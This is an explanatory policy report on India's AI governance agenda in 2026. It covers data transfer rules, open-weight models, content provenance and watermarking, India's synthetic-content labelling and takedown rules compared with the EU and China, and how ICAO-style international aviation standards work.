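The Act allows companies to send personal data abroad, but section 16 lets the government restrict transfers to particular countries. Under the Rules, the government can also set conditions on giving the data to a foreign state or a body it controls. If a committee of officials recommends it, the government can require the largest or most sensitive data users to keep certain kinds of personal data in India. Other Indian laws can impose stricter limits. The new transfer rules, like the farmer's rights, start in May 2027.

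This part of the law comes closest to "national rights over data". The farmer can stop her recordings from going to America by refusing consent, but the notice she receives does not have to name the destination country. The government can stop the transfer even if she has consented. The law is not a general ban on exports, however, and a company can plan on moving most data freely until the government issues an order.

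### The "trusted global data framework"

At the Leaders' Plenary, Modi proposed a trusted global data framework for AI training, which he called "essential". He quoted the engineers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" and argued that nobody can trust a system's output unless its data is "secure, balanced, and reliable". PMIndia's summary of the proposal gives no further details.

To keep data secure, developers would have to prevent theft and tampering. To make it balanced, they would need enough examples from the people who will use the system, such as rural Odia speakers as well as office workers in Delhi. To show that it is reliable, they would have to record where it came from and check a sample for mistakes. A framework could be a voluntary checklist, a certificate for datasets or a treaty on how data crosses borders. Modi did not say which of these he wanted, who would inspect a dataset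 or whether the people in it would be paid.

The idea made little further progress in 2026. The New Delhi Declaration, as published by the Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention it, though it recognises a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Modi left the idea out of his four suggestions to the G7 in June. The framework would be difficult to reconcile with sovereignty, because a global dataset can only be balanced if many countries contribute to it, and each could invoke its national rights to keep its data at home.

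### "Not a monopoly, but a multiplier"

When Modi explained Accessible and Inclusive, the second A in MANAV, he did not name a monopolist. The foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* is a little more direct and describes computing power, data and models as limited to "a few global players". The government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (2025) also pointed to "urban hubs" in a December 2025 white paper, so these resources are concentrated within India too. The Mainstream (2025) reported the paper's estimate that India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only 3% of its data-centre capacity. These figures help explain why officials often discuss sovereignty and access together.

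PIB's main evidence for this principle is India's shared computers and datasets. These usefully lower a start-up's cost of entering the market, but they don't limit a company that already dominates it. Competition law would do that, but PIB lists no competition measure under this principle.

Language is the part of access that matters most to ordinary users. A speech system learns from recordings, and it makes more mistakes in languages and accents that are rare in those recordings. Suppose a system recognises 95% of words in city Hindi but 80% in the farmer's dialect of Odia. If the mistakes are independent, it will get every word of a ten-word question right about 60% of the time in Hindi and 11% of the time in her dialect. A seemingly modest gap in word accuracy could therefore make the service useless to her.

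The government's main tool here is Bhashini, a platform for translation and speech in Indian languages. BharatGen, a government-backed Indian model, supports 22 Indian languages, according to *Modi's AI Vision* (2026). This is progress for people whom English-language products exclude, but the number of languages doesn't measure how well the model works in each. An error rate for each language, with separate figures for rural speakers and women, would be a better measure. Better models would need more recordings from farmers, so inclusion depends on the data that the sovereignty principle is supposed to protect.

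### AI on public infrastructure

The white paper recommended three routes to wider access, according to NDTV's *Centre releases guide to make AI tools accessible to all in India*: better data, affordable computing, and links between AI and digital public infrastructure. With such links, a crop-loan start-up could use Aadhaar to verify a farmer's identity, Bhashini to talk to her and UPI to pay her. It would have to build only the part that assesses the loan.

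The idea has supporters outside the government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* recommends public infrastructure for datasets, models and the interfaces software uses to access them, with UPI as a precedent. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, published a case for openness, from cloud platforms to models, to prevent vendor lock-in, where a customer cannot afford to leave a supplier.

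The comparison with UPI has limits. A payment is a short message in a standard format, and handling one more costs very little. An AI system needs computing power for every answer, and somebody has to keep replacing the model as better ones appear. A public service that runs on one foreign company's model would also give that company more users while leaving it in control. For AI, the government would need to fund the running costs and make sure it could switch models, and having built UPI doesn't automatically achieve either.

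### A charter for diffusion

Modi's international version of wide access is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Saurabh Garg, the senior civil servant at India's statistics ministry, chaired the summit's working group on the subject, which included more than 30 countries. *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026) explains that the group started from consultations instead of the positions of the leading AI countries. Its members worried about scarce computing power, poor access to good data and dependence on outside platforms. They produced the Charter and a platform called MAITRI, which is meant to connect governments and researchers to these resources so that each country doesn't have to start from scratch. Garg traced the approach to Aadhaar and UPI.

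In the Ministry of External Affairs' text of the summit's final declaration, governments "take note of" the Charter, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without committing anyone to it, and call it "voluntary and non-binding". Carnegie India's conversation notes overstate its status by describing it as a "collective commitment" that the summit adopted in the declaration. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) gave the Charter's aim as affordable access to basic AI resources, but no signatory promised any computing time, datasets or money in the Declaration. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, could therefore sign without giving up anything.

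The Charter may still be useful if countries put resources into MAITRI. Garg said the real work was only beginning. A reasonable test in 2027 would be how many hours of computing a university in a poor country has received through MAITRI.

### Modi's case for open code

In the address, Modi complained that some countries and companies see AI as a "strategic asset" to be developed confidentially. He said India believes AI will benefit the world only when it is shared, and that once code is open, "millions of young minds" can make it "safer and better".

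This argument comes from ordinary software, where anyone can read open code and report a mistake. It applies less directly to AI because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can find faults just by reading them. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, though often without the training data. Outsiders can then test, study and further train the model, but they may not be able to discover whose recordings went into it.

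India would gain a lot from good open-weight models, including more sovereignty. The advice service could run one on its own machines in Odisha, so the farmer's recordings would never leave the state. It could also improve the model's Odia, and no foreign supplier could cut the service off.

The models are also good enough for most such work. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A farmer would hardly notice the difference. But India would still depend on a foreign company to train the next model, and if that company stopped publishing its weights, Indian users would be left with a model that slowly went out of date.

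A short lag between closed and open models is less welcome where the same ability can do harm. The research group Epoch AI measured the gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If the gap stays that size and a closed model can break into a bank's network today, an equivalent will be available to download in six to seven months. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and its developer cannot monitor how they use it or recall the copies.

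Open access also helps defenders, since a bank can use the same model to find its own weaknesses before attackers do. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly people can fix those weaknesses. A software company may fix a flaw in days, but a small hospital can take months to install the update. There is no quick fix for a new biological threat. Modi's case is therefore strong for the models that most start-ups and ministries need but weak for the few that could do the most damage, and he made no exception for them. The governments in New Delhi were more careful and endorsed open-source applications only "where appropriate".

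### The request at the G7

At the summit of the G7 group of rich democracies in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026, Modi argued that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all are, according to the Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026). He asked that "democratic nations" have access to frontier models, the most capable ones, so that they could protect critical systems, which would include power grids and banks. He also repeated his call for common standards. In a post on X quoted in IANS's *G7 Summit* (2026), he widened the request to "all democratic countries".

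Five days earlier, the US Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Modi named no company, country or export control in his speech, and the foreign ministry's statement, as IANS reported it, did not connect the two events, though their timing suggests they may be related.

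The request is narrower than his case for open code. A government can contract to use a closed model on its developer's servers without holding the weights. The developer can then check who its customers are and close an account that attackers have taken over. These controls make the request easier to defend on safety grounds, but they leave the user with the dependence on the supplier and the supplier's government that sovereignty is supposed to prevent.

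Limiting access to democracies also fits poorly with Modi's premise that every country's security depends on everyone else's. If he is right, an undemocratic country with badly protected networks is a danger to India as well. The best reason for the limit is that some governments would use the models to attack. But somebody has to decide which countries count as democratic, and parts of the Global South, for which India wants wider access, might not qualify.

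### Do sovereignty and sharing conflict?

One argument that the two principles conflict is that a right over data includes a right to withhold it. If every country kept its recordings at home, India could still train good models on the speech of 1.4 billion people, but neighbouring Bhutan, with fewer than a million, would struggle. The countries that most need shared resources would lose the most. India would also be asking other countries to share their best models while keeping the power to withhold its own data. PIB's hope for a "strategically autonomous" AI industry is hard to distinguish from the "strategic asset" thinking that Modi criticised in the same week.

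Defenders of the vision can answer that sovereignty means deciding the terms on which to share. PIB wrote of "self-reliance without digital isolation". Modi mainly wants to protect data and open up code, so India could publish a speech model without publishing the farmers' recordings used to train it. Other countries could adapt the model to their own languages and run it on their own machines, which would make them more independent too. India has done something similar with digital public infrastructure, which it controls at home and shares abroad.

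This answer works well for code and finished models, as long as developers check that a model does not repeat private material from its training data. It works less well for raw datasets and frontier models, because a country or company that holds them can gain by keeping them from others. Much then depends on who has the right. If it belongs to the farmers, they can let both an Indian university and a Kenyan start-up use their recordings. If it belongs to the state, a government could withhold the recordings and trade them for access to a frontier model. That might be a good deal for India, but it would treat the farmers' data as a strategic asset.

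## Authenticity labels for AI-made content

The most specific standard Modi asked for in February 2026 was for marking AI-made content. In PMIndia's English text of the inaugural address, he compared the authenticity labels he wanted to the nutrition labels on food. He added that watermarking and "clear source standards" become more necessary as AI produces more text, images and videos.

Modi left most of the design open, including who should write the standard, who should attach the label, whether a retouched photograph needs one, and what a platform should do with a file that has none. He also wanted labels to identify both AI-made and real content. An AI company can mark whatever its model produces, but showing that a video is real takes evidence from the camera that filmed it, and most footage has no such evidence.

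Authenticity labels are harder to check than food labels. If an inspector doubts a nutrition label, a laboratory can measure the sugar, but there is no equally dependable test for whether a video is AI-made. Fraudsters can also choose software that adds no label, so a labelling standard will mostly reach ordinary users of well-known apps. That is still useful, because a joke or an advertisement can mislead many people once somebody reposts it without its context.

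### Visible labels and signed metadata

A visible label is a line of text or an icon on a picture, or a spoken notice before a recording. People can understand it without special software, but anyone can crop it out of the picture or cut it from the start of the recording.

Provenance metadata, the data attached to a file that records where it came from and how it changed, is harder to fake. The best-known open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. An AI video app that follows the standard goes through these steps:

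1. The app writes a record of which software made the video and when, including a statement that the video is AI-generated.
2. It computes a hash of the video, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered even one pixel, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A separate organisation, which has checked the developer's identity, certifies that the key belongs to that developer.
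4. A viewer's software computes the hash again and checks the signature. If both match, nobody has changed the video or the record since the app signed them.

Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so an honest edit leaves a history.

The signature proves who made the statement, but a dishonest developer can sign a false one. Platforms therefore need a list of signers they trust. A more common problem is lost metadata, which people can remove deliberately or by accident (Center for Data Innovation, 2024). A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the old record. A platform can also infer very little from missing metadata, since most genuine photographs never had a signed record.

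A digital fingerprint can partly make up for lost metadata. The app's developer stores a compact description of the video in a database, and a platform checks uploads against it. A match can still identify the video, although the method may fail if somebody has altered the content substantially.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark in plain text has to be in the choice of words, because there are no pixels to mark. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one piece of a word) and usually has several good options. At each step, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary in half. It labels one half "green" and makes the model slightly more likely to pick from it. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can repeat the division and count the green words.

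An unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words by chance. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically differs from 100, is the square root of 200 × ½ × ½, or 7.07. If the detector finds 140 green words, 40 more than expected, the score is 40 ÷ 7.07 = 5.66. About one unmarked text in 130 million would score that high.

If somebody paraphrases the text and the count falls to 110, the score drops to 1.41. About one unmarked text in eleven would score at least that high, so the result is inconclusive. To cut the count that far, the paraphraser has to disturb about three quarters of the word choices. Another AI model can do this in seconds, and it can replace fewer words than that, because changing one word also changes how the detector divides the vocabulary for the next.

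| Text | Words | Green words | Expected by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked essay | 200 | 140 | 100 | 5.66 |
| The same essay, paraphrased | 200 | 110 | 100 | 1.41 |
| Long report, paraphrased to the same degree | 1,600 | 880 | 800 | 4.00 |
| Watermarked social media post | 20 | 14 | 10 | 1.79 |

Length affects detection as much as editing does. An unedited short post scores only 1.79, while a long report remains detectable after heavy paraphrasing.

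A platform also has to decide what score is high enough. If it flags everything above 4, it will wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 30,000. A platform that checks 100 million unmarked texts of this length a day would wrongly accuse roughly 3,000 people of using AI. The real number could be higher, because the calculation treats every word as independent and people repeat themselves. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more watermarked texts.

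Image and video watermarks use the same statistical idea, with a faint pattern spread over many pixels or frames. They can survive the loss of metadata and some compression, but heavy editing can make them undetectable.

The need for secrecy also complicates a global standard. Someone with unlimited access to a detector can keep editing a file until the score drops, and someone with the key can stamp the watermark on a genuine document to make it look AI-made. Developers therefore have good reason to guard their keys, but a platform needs to check for marks from dozens of developers.

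Modi's call for labels is also in tension with his case for open code. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watermark every answer, but a person who has downloaded an open-weight model can usually switch the watermarking off.

All these gaps affect what people should infer from content that has no label. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 videos on a platform are AI-made, and that the platform labels 60% of those and 1% of the real ones. Of the 128 videos it labels, 120 are AI-made, so 94% of the labels are correct. But 80 of the 872 unlabelled videos are also AI-made. Viewers who take a missing label as proof that a video is real will be wrong about one time in eleven, and the videos that fool them may well be the ones whose makers deliberately removed the marks.

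### What India's rules require

India had already issued binding labelling rules when Modi spoke. MeitY (2026) published them on 10 February as an amendment to the country's information technology rules, and they took effect on 20 February, the day after his address. A correction six days later changed only some references to criminal statutes.

The rules regulate "synthetically generated information", which means audio, images and video that are created or altered with a computer, appear real, and depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for the genuine thing. This includes a cloned voice or a picture of someone at an event that never happened, according to MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, an unofficial copy of the ministry's frequently asked questions. Obvious cartoons are excluded, and so is text, although Modi named text first in his speech. The watermark in the example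 above therefore has no role under these rules.

The definition excludes routine, good-faith editing that doesn't change the meaning, such as correcting brightness. It also excludes translation, accessibility features and illustrative material in documents or lessons, as long as nobody produces a false record.

Any online service that lets people make or share synthetic content must block unlawful content, including child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, forged documents, help with obtaining weapons, and depictions of real people or events that are likely to deceive. The service must prominently label the rest, and audio files must start with a spoken notice. Where technically feasible, the service must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, with a unique identifier for the system that made the content. It must not offer users a way to remove the label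 or the metadata.

Social media platforms with at least five million registered users in India must also ask users before publication whether the content is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and add a label if either the user or the check confirms it. Platforms therefore need a detector that works on content from any source, including tools that don't mark their output. The rules require only "reasonable and proportionate" measures, an acknowledgement that no detector catches everything.

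A company that breaks the rules can lose its legal immunity for what users post. This is a serious threat to a social network, which could become liable for millions of posts. Ravindran and colleagues pointed out that it is a weaker threat to the developer of an AI video generator, who may not have the immunity to begin with.

The amendment also shortened the time for removing content and answering complaints:

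| Trigger | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or reasoned government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other requests for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour deadline applies to any unlawful content, whether or not AI was used to make it. If a senior police officer with written authority sends a notice at 11:00, the platform must comply by 14:00.

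The draft that MeitY (2025) put out for comment in October did not include these deadlines. The final rules also loosened some of the labelling requirements. The draft had covered any artificial information that reasonably appeared authentic, including text, and would have required a visible label to fill at least 10% of the picture. The final rules no longer cover text and require only that the label be prominent, which gives designers more freedom but less certainty about what is enough. Other requirements became stricter. The final rules require both a label and metadata, rather than one or the other, and extend the duty from services that create synthetic content to those that publish or share it.

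### Free expression and the courts

A company with three hours to act can't examine many orders carefully. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, warned that platforms may rely more on automated systems and take down parody, satire or political commentary before anyone has much chance to challenge an order. Platforms also have a legal incentive to remove content. They may lose their immunity if they leave unlawful content up, but the amendment confirms that they won't lose it for removing content in compliance with the rules.

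The government has mainly replied by pointing to the exemptions and the harm from deepfakes. A day after publishing the rules, the ministry clarified that educational material and technical corrections need no label if they don't misrepresent anything, as ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* reported. In August the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament that labels and traceable metadata help users identify synthetic material and prevent deception, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Officials also argue that the 36-hour takedown deadline was too slow for viral content.

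There is a strong case for removing a fake nude image quickly, because it can do most of its damage in an afternoon. Labels also have support outside the government. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, welcomed the aim of transparency in its comments on the draft. But the exemptions deal only with what needs a label, so they don't help someone whose lawful post is removed because an official wrongly called it illegal.

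That person may not even learn that an order exists. The rules do not require anyone to tell users about takedown orders, but in October a High Court held that natural justice does (Hindustan Times, *In spotlight after HC ruling*, 2026). This matters because there are so many orders. *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that government agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026 through Sahyog, an official portal. The social network X, which had already challenged the portal in court, asked the Gujarat High Court in August to modify a direction to join Sahyog (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026).

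The biggest dispute concerns another clause of the February amendment, Rule 4(4). Large platforms previously had to "endeavour" to use automated tools against copies of content they had already removed. They must now use such tools, and the clause covers anything "exactly identical" to content removed after an official order. Sinha found in Meta's own figures that the company restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies and says it is still refining the system.

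On 25 November, Manu Jain, who runs social media for the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, challenged the clause in the Delhi High Court. He alleges that Meta used the name and photographs of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, as keywords for blocking posts. According to Jha (2026), in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court*, the blocked items included birthday wishes, a wedding invitation and a post about Gandhi's lecture at the University of Chicago, which Meta restored the same day. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) has brought its own case over two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings, and the court issued notice in that case on 19 November. Meta opposed Jain's petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned his case until 18 January 2027.

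Jain's account of how Meta's system works is still an allegation. A system that matches only images could also explain the blocked posts, because it would block a birthday greeting that used the same photograph of Gandhi as an unlawful post. Either way, the figures are good evidence that automated removal grew enormously, but they don't show how many of the 5.44 million items were lawful or how well platforms label AI-made content.

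In November, the government also advised streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

### Labelling duties in the EU and China

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark AI-made audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Professional users must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. For obviously artistic or satirical work, a discreet disclosure is enough.

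The EU AI Act's duties to disclose began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith notes that an amendment gave providers until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, so in the first week of December the full scheme had applied for only a few days. The voluntary code of practice describes ways for companies to comply, but the Act doesn't require a particular technology. The Act's *Recital 133* lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods and fingerprints, alone or in combination, and states that they should be reliable and interoperable as far as is technically feasible.

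China started earlier, with rules that took effect in January 2023 and introduced a combination of visible and hidden labels, according to ocpl's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. New Measures and a compulsory technical standard followed on 1 September 2025. They cover text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes, whether or not the content looks real. Fake recordings of Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, show why officials cared about voices as well as faces. The recordings drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

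Chinese providers must add a visible or audible label where the rules require one, and put hidden metadata in the file that identifies the provider and the item. The label must also appear in files that users download or export. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Zhipu AI's chatbot adds a disclaimer to text that users copy. The Measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools to do so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*.

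The most useful part of China's labelling rules for other countries is how they handle uncertainty. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) summarises the rules, which require platforms to check uploads and match their warnings to the evidence. Platforms tell viewers that content is AI-made if the metadata confirms it, that it may be AI-made if only the user has declared it, and that they suspect it is AI-made if they find other traces. The Indian rules use a single label for all three cases.

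| | India | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Realistic audio, images and video of people or events | Machine-readable marks on all four media; disclosure of deepfakes and some text | Text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes |
| Who labels | Services that make or share the content; large platforms | Providers mark; professional users disclose | Providers and platforms |
| Hidden mark | Permanent metadata or similar, with an identifier for the system | Any suitable technique | Metadata identifying the provider and the item |
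| Checks on uploads | Large platforms, before publication | None under the AI Act | Platforms, with graded warnings |
| In force | 20 February 2026 | 2 August and 2 December 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

The three systems are all meant to let people see that content is artificial and let software detect it. India and China also want to trace content to the system that made it. The three systems differ most on who has to act when the original mark is gone.

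### A video travels from Pune to Lyon

Suppose a film student in Pune uses an Indian app to make a realistic scene of a flood in Lyon for a short thriller. The app adds a visible label, signed metadata and a watermark, as the Indian rules allow. She sends the clip to a friend in France through a messaging service that compresses it and drops the metadata. He crops out the label and posts the clip on a European video platform with the caption "Lyon this morning".

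The platform's software finds no metadata. The watermark may have survived, but only the Indian developer has the detector. A shared standard would have to let platforms query the detector, perhaps through a service that answers yes or no and limits queries so that forgers can't test their fakes against it repeatedly. If the metadata had survived, the platform would still need to know whether to trust the app's signature. Somebody would have to keep the list of approved signers and decide how a small Indian start-up gets on it.

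The law leaves a gap as well. The app has met India's requirements, and it may also count as a provider under the AI Act because people in the EU are watching its output. The Act's duty to disclose deepfakes binds professional users, so it doesn't apply to the friend, who is acting privately. The Act also doesn't require the platform to check his upload, although a separate EU law covers the risks from very large platforms. In India, a large platform would have had to ask him whether the clip was synthetic and check his answer. A standard for file formats alone would not settle which of these rules apply when content crosses a border.

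Governments would also have to agree on what needs a label. The flood is an event, so both the Indian and the European rules cover it. If the student had made a realistic picture of an empty Lyon square with a cathedral that doesn't exist, the Indian definition might not apply, because the picture shows no person or event. The European definition of a deepfake includes objects and places, and would probably cover the picture if viewers were likely to believe it.

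The hardest case is a real flood in Lyon. A resident films the water with her phone, whose software sharpens the picture, and the platform wrongly labels her video as AI-made. People who need to leave their homes may ignore the video. She needs a way to get the label removed within minutes, and the platform needs evidence that she is right. Signed metadata from her phone would help, but only if the phone supports it and she is willing to attach a record that may reveal when and where she was filming. A protester filming the police could have good reason to leave it off, so a standard that treats every unsigned video as suspect would disadvantage the people with the most to fear from being identified.

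## The proposed global compact, and how aviation and shipping rules work

The global compact Modi proposed in the ANI interview would cover much more than labels, but he specified almost none of its design. Governments have spent many decades working out the equivalent details for aircraft and ships, his two examples.

### The four elements

In PMIndia's transcript of the interview, Modi says that the compact should rest on certain principles, including:

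- effective human oversight
- safety-by-design
- transparency
- strict prohibitions on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism

Human oversight, safety-by-design and transparency concern how companies build and run AI systems. Human oversight means a person can check and overrule a system's decisions. Safety-by-design means developers address dangers while building a system instead of adding safeguards after its release. Modi did not explain transparency, but his "glass box" remarks two days later suggest that he had companies' safety rules in mind.

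The prohibitions concern what people do with AI. Taken literally, a strict ban on deepfakes would go further than India's rules, which allow a realistic fake if it is lawful and labeled. The film student in Pune could publish her flood scene under those rules but perhaps not under the ban. Modi probably meant deepfakes that deceive or abuse people.

Using AI to commit a crime is already illegal, so a ban would add something only if it required governments to help each other investigate, or developers to make their systems refuse such requests. Countries may also struggle to agree on what counts as terrorism. India proposed a UN convention against terrorism in 1996, and the negotiations stalled over the definition.

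### Did Modi propose a treaty?

Modi compares AI with aviation and shipping later in the same answer, after describing Indian measures such as the Safety Institute, the labelling rules and a framework for assessing risks to women, children and the elderly. He points out that the two industries have global norms "to ensure safety and accountability across borders", and argues that the world must work towards common principles and standards for AI. He does not say that the compact itself should work like the rules for aircraft.

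The English transcript does not contain the word "treaty", but people may infer one from the comparison with aviation and shipping, whose systems both rest on treaties. A compact need not be legally binding. Governments adopted the UN's Global Compact for Migration in 2018 and its Global Digital Compact in 2024, and neither is binding. The Tribune's *India should be among top 3 AI giants* (2026) reported the interview as a call for common AI standards, and the transcript supports no more than that.

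### The G7 version

Modi returned to the idea on 17 June 2026 at the G7 summit in Evian, where leaders discussed AI over a working lunch (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *G7 Evian Summit*, 2026). He suggested "common standards, testing frameworks, and regulatory sandboxes" (supervised trials) for putting AI into use, in the English translation from the Embassy of India, Kathmandu. He again cited civil aviation and maritime transport, where he said common global rules had benefited all countries. *PM Modi calls for human-centric AI and Global Cooperation at G7 Summit* (IANS, 2026) also reported that he cited the two industries.

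This is more practical than the February wording. With a shared testing framework, a developer could test a model once and show the results to regulators in several countries, if they trusted the tester. In a joint sandbox, Indian and French regulators could watch the same trial of a medical system. Modi did not go into this level of detail.

PMIndia's summary of the session has "regulatory guidelines" where the translation has "regulatory sandboxes". Guidelines would apply to companies generally, while a sandbox would apply only to those taking part in a trial. The summary is probably wrong, because Modi wrote "sandboxes" in a post on X that day.

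Modi kept only part of the compact's content in Evian, and he did not use the phrase "global compact". Safety-by-design became the first of his four suggestions. He asked for cooperation against deepfakes, with watermarks and tools for authenticating content, instead of strict prohibitions on them. He mentioned human control only when describing the Pope's message on AI, and he did not mention transparency. Governments would find the G7 version easier to accept, partly because it requires less of them.

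### Four things Modi left open

Neither statement specifies an institution to write the standards, a legal form for them, a method of inspection or a penalty. Aviation and shipping have all four. Two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), handle regulation at the international level.

| Left open by Modi | International aviation | International shipping |
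|---|---|---|
| Institution | ICAO | IMO |
| Legal form | The Chicago Convention of 1944, with technical standards in annexes | The safety convention SOLAS of 1974, alongside other treaties |
| Inspection | The country that registers the aircraft, then the country where it lands; ICAO audits governments | The country whose flag the ship flies, then the countries whose ports it visits |
| Penalties | National law; loss of access to other countries; loss of votes in ICAO | National law; detention in port |

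### How ICAO adopts a standard

Fifty-two countries sent delegates to Chicago in late 1944 to plan for air travel after the war. Their treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), begins by recognising that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. On its own, that principle could have made international flying very difficult, because a plane might have had to meet different rules in each country. The countries therefore promised to make their rules as uniform as practicable and assigned ICAO to write common ones.

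ICAO has 193 member countries. By its own account, it manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, including those on pilots' licences, aircraft design, radio communication and accident investigation. Most are in 19 annexes to the Convention, so governments can update a rule about runway markings without renegotiating the treaty.

A new standard typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption. Technical experts work on it first, and then the Air Navigation Commission recommends it to the ICAO Council, which is made up of 36 elected countries. Adoption requires two thirds of the Council, or 24 votes. The standard then takes effect after a set period unless a majority of the 193 member countries, at least 97, register their disapproval.

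According to a guide called *ICAO Amendment Process*, the Council typically adopts an amendment in March, it becomes effective about four months after the Council's session, and countries should be applying it by November. The guide says that a majority of countries has never disapproved an amendment. One likely reason is that serious objections come up before the Council votes, since the Convention reserves places on it for the countries most important in air transport and for every major region.

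### How a country opts out

A country can still decline to follow a standard, and ICAO cannot overrule it. Under Article 38 of the Convention, the country must tell ICAO how its practice differs, and ICAO then informs the other members. After an amendment, the country has sixty days to report the difference or say what it plans to do. ICAO describes interpreting and implementing its standards as a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of each state in its FAQ. The main exception is the high seas, where no country controls the airspace and the international rules of the air apply directly.

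Opting out can be expensive because other members may then refuse to recognise a country's certificates. An aircraft on an international flight needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registers it, and its pilots need licences from that country too. Other members have to recognise these documents if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Without this recognition, an airline that flies to 40 countries might have to put every plane through 40 examinations.

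If a country's requirements fall below the minimum, other countries no longer have to recognise its certificates. Its airlines then need permission from each country they want to enter.

Mutual recognition also depends on trust, because a government could copy ICAO's standards into its law and never inspect a plane. ICAO addresses this problem by auditing governments, not individual airlines. IFATCA's *How ICAO works*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, lists compliance audits among the agency's tasks. Auditors check whether a country has the laws, trained inspectors and procedures it needs to license crews and supervise airlines. ICAO publishes results, so other governments can take them into account.

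In January 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded that India was not supervising its airlines to ICAO's standards and lowered the country's safety rating. Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. The FAA restored the rating in April 2015, after India had strengthened its regulator. The United States acted without an order from ICAO, using control over its own airspace to press India to meet ICAO's standards.

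### A flight from Delhi to Paris

An invented standard can show how the real checks work. Suppose ICAO has adopted a standard requiring new types of airliner to have two smoke detectors in each cargo hold. Older planes can keep flying with one, because the Convention exempts any type whose prototype is submitted to the authorities for certification before the standard is three years old. An Indian airline buys a plane of a newer type and plans to fly it from Delhi to Paris.

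1. **Indian law.** The government writes the two-detector rule into its own regulations. From then on, the airline would break Indian law by ignoring it.
2. **Certification.** India's aviation regulator issues a certificate of airworthiness once it is satisfied that the plane meets the rules, or validates a certificate from another country.
3. **Permission.** The airline cannot run scheduled flights to Paris without France's authorisation. France recognises the plane's certificate because India's requirements meet the international minimum.
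4. **Landing.** French officials may search the plane and inspect its papers, as long as they don't delay it unreasonably. The papers include the certificate, the crew's licences and a log of the plane's journeys.

Suppose India decides one detector is enough. It reports the difference to ICAO, which informs the other 192 members. The plane's certificate must list the missing detector, and the plane cannot enter France, or any other country on the way, without that country's permission. The Convention allows India to set a different rule, but the airline may be unable to fly the plane to Paris, so it would probably install the second detector even if Indian law did not require it.

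If a fire in the hold injures somebody after the plane lands, France must open an inquiry, let India appoint observers, and send India the findings. Those findings can lead to repairs on similar planes in other countries, and sometimes to a new international standard.

No ICAO official takes part in the checks in Delhi or Paris. Impactpool's *ICAO*, a job site's description of the agency, compares it to Interpol, which is not an international police force. ICAO likewise cannot close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for poor safety.

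The Convention does contain penalties for defying a decision in a dispute. If countries cannot settle a dispute by negotiation, the ICAO Council decides it, and the losing country can appeal to arbitrators or an international court. If the Council finds that an airline is defying the final decision, every member country must keep that airline out of its airspace. A country that does not comply loses its votes in ICAO. ICAO can impose that penalty itself, but it depends on governments to turn the airline away.

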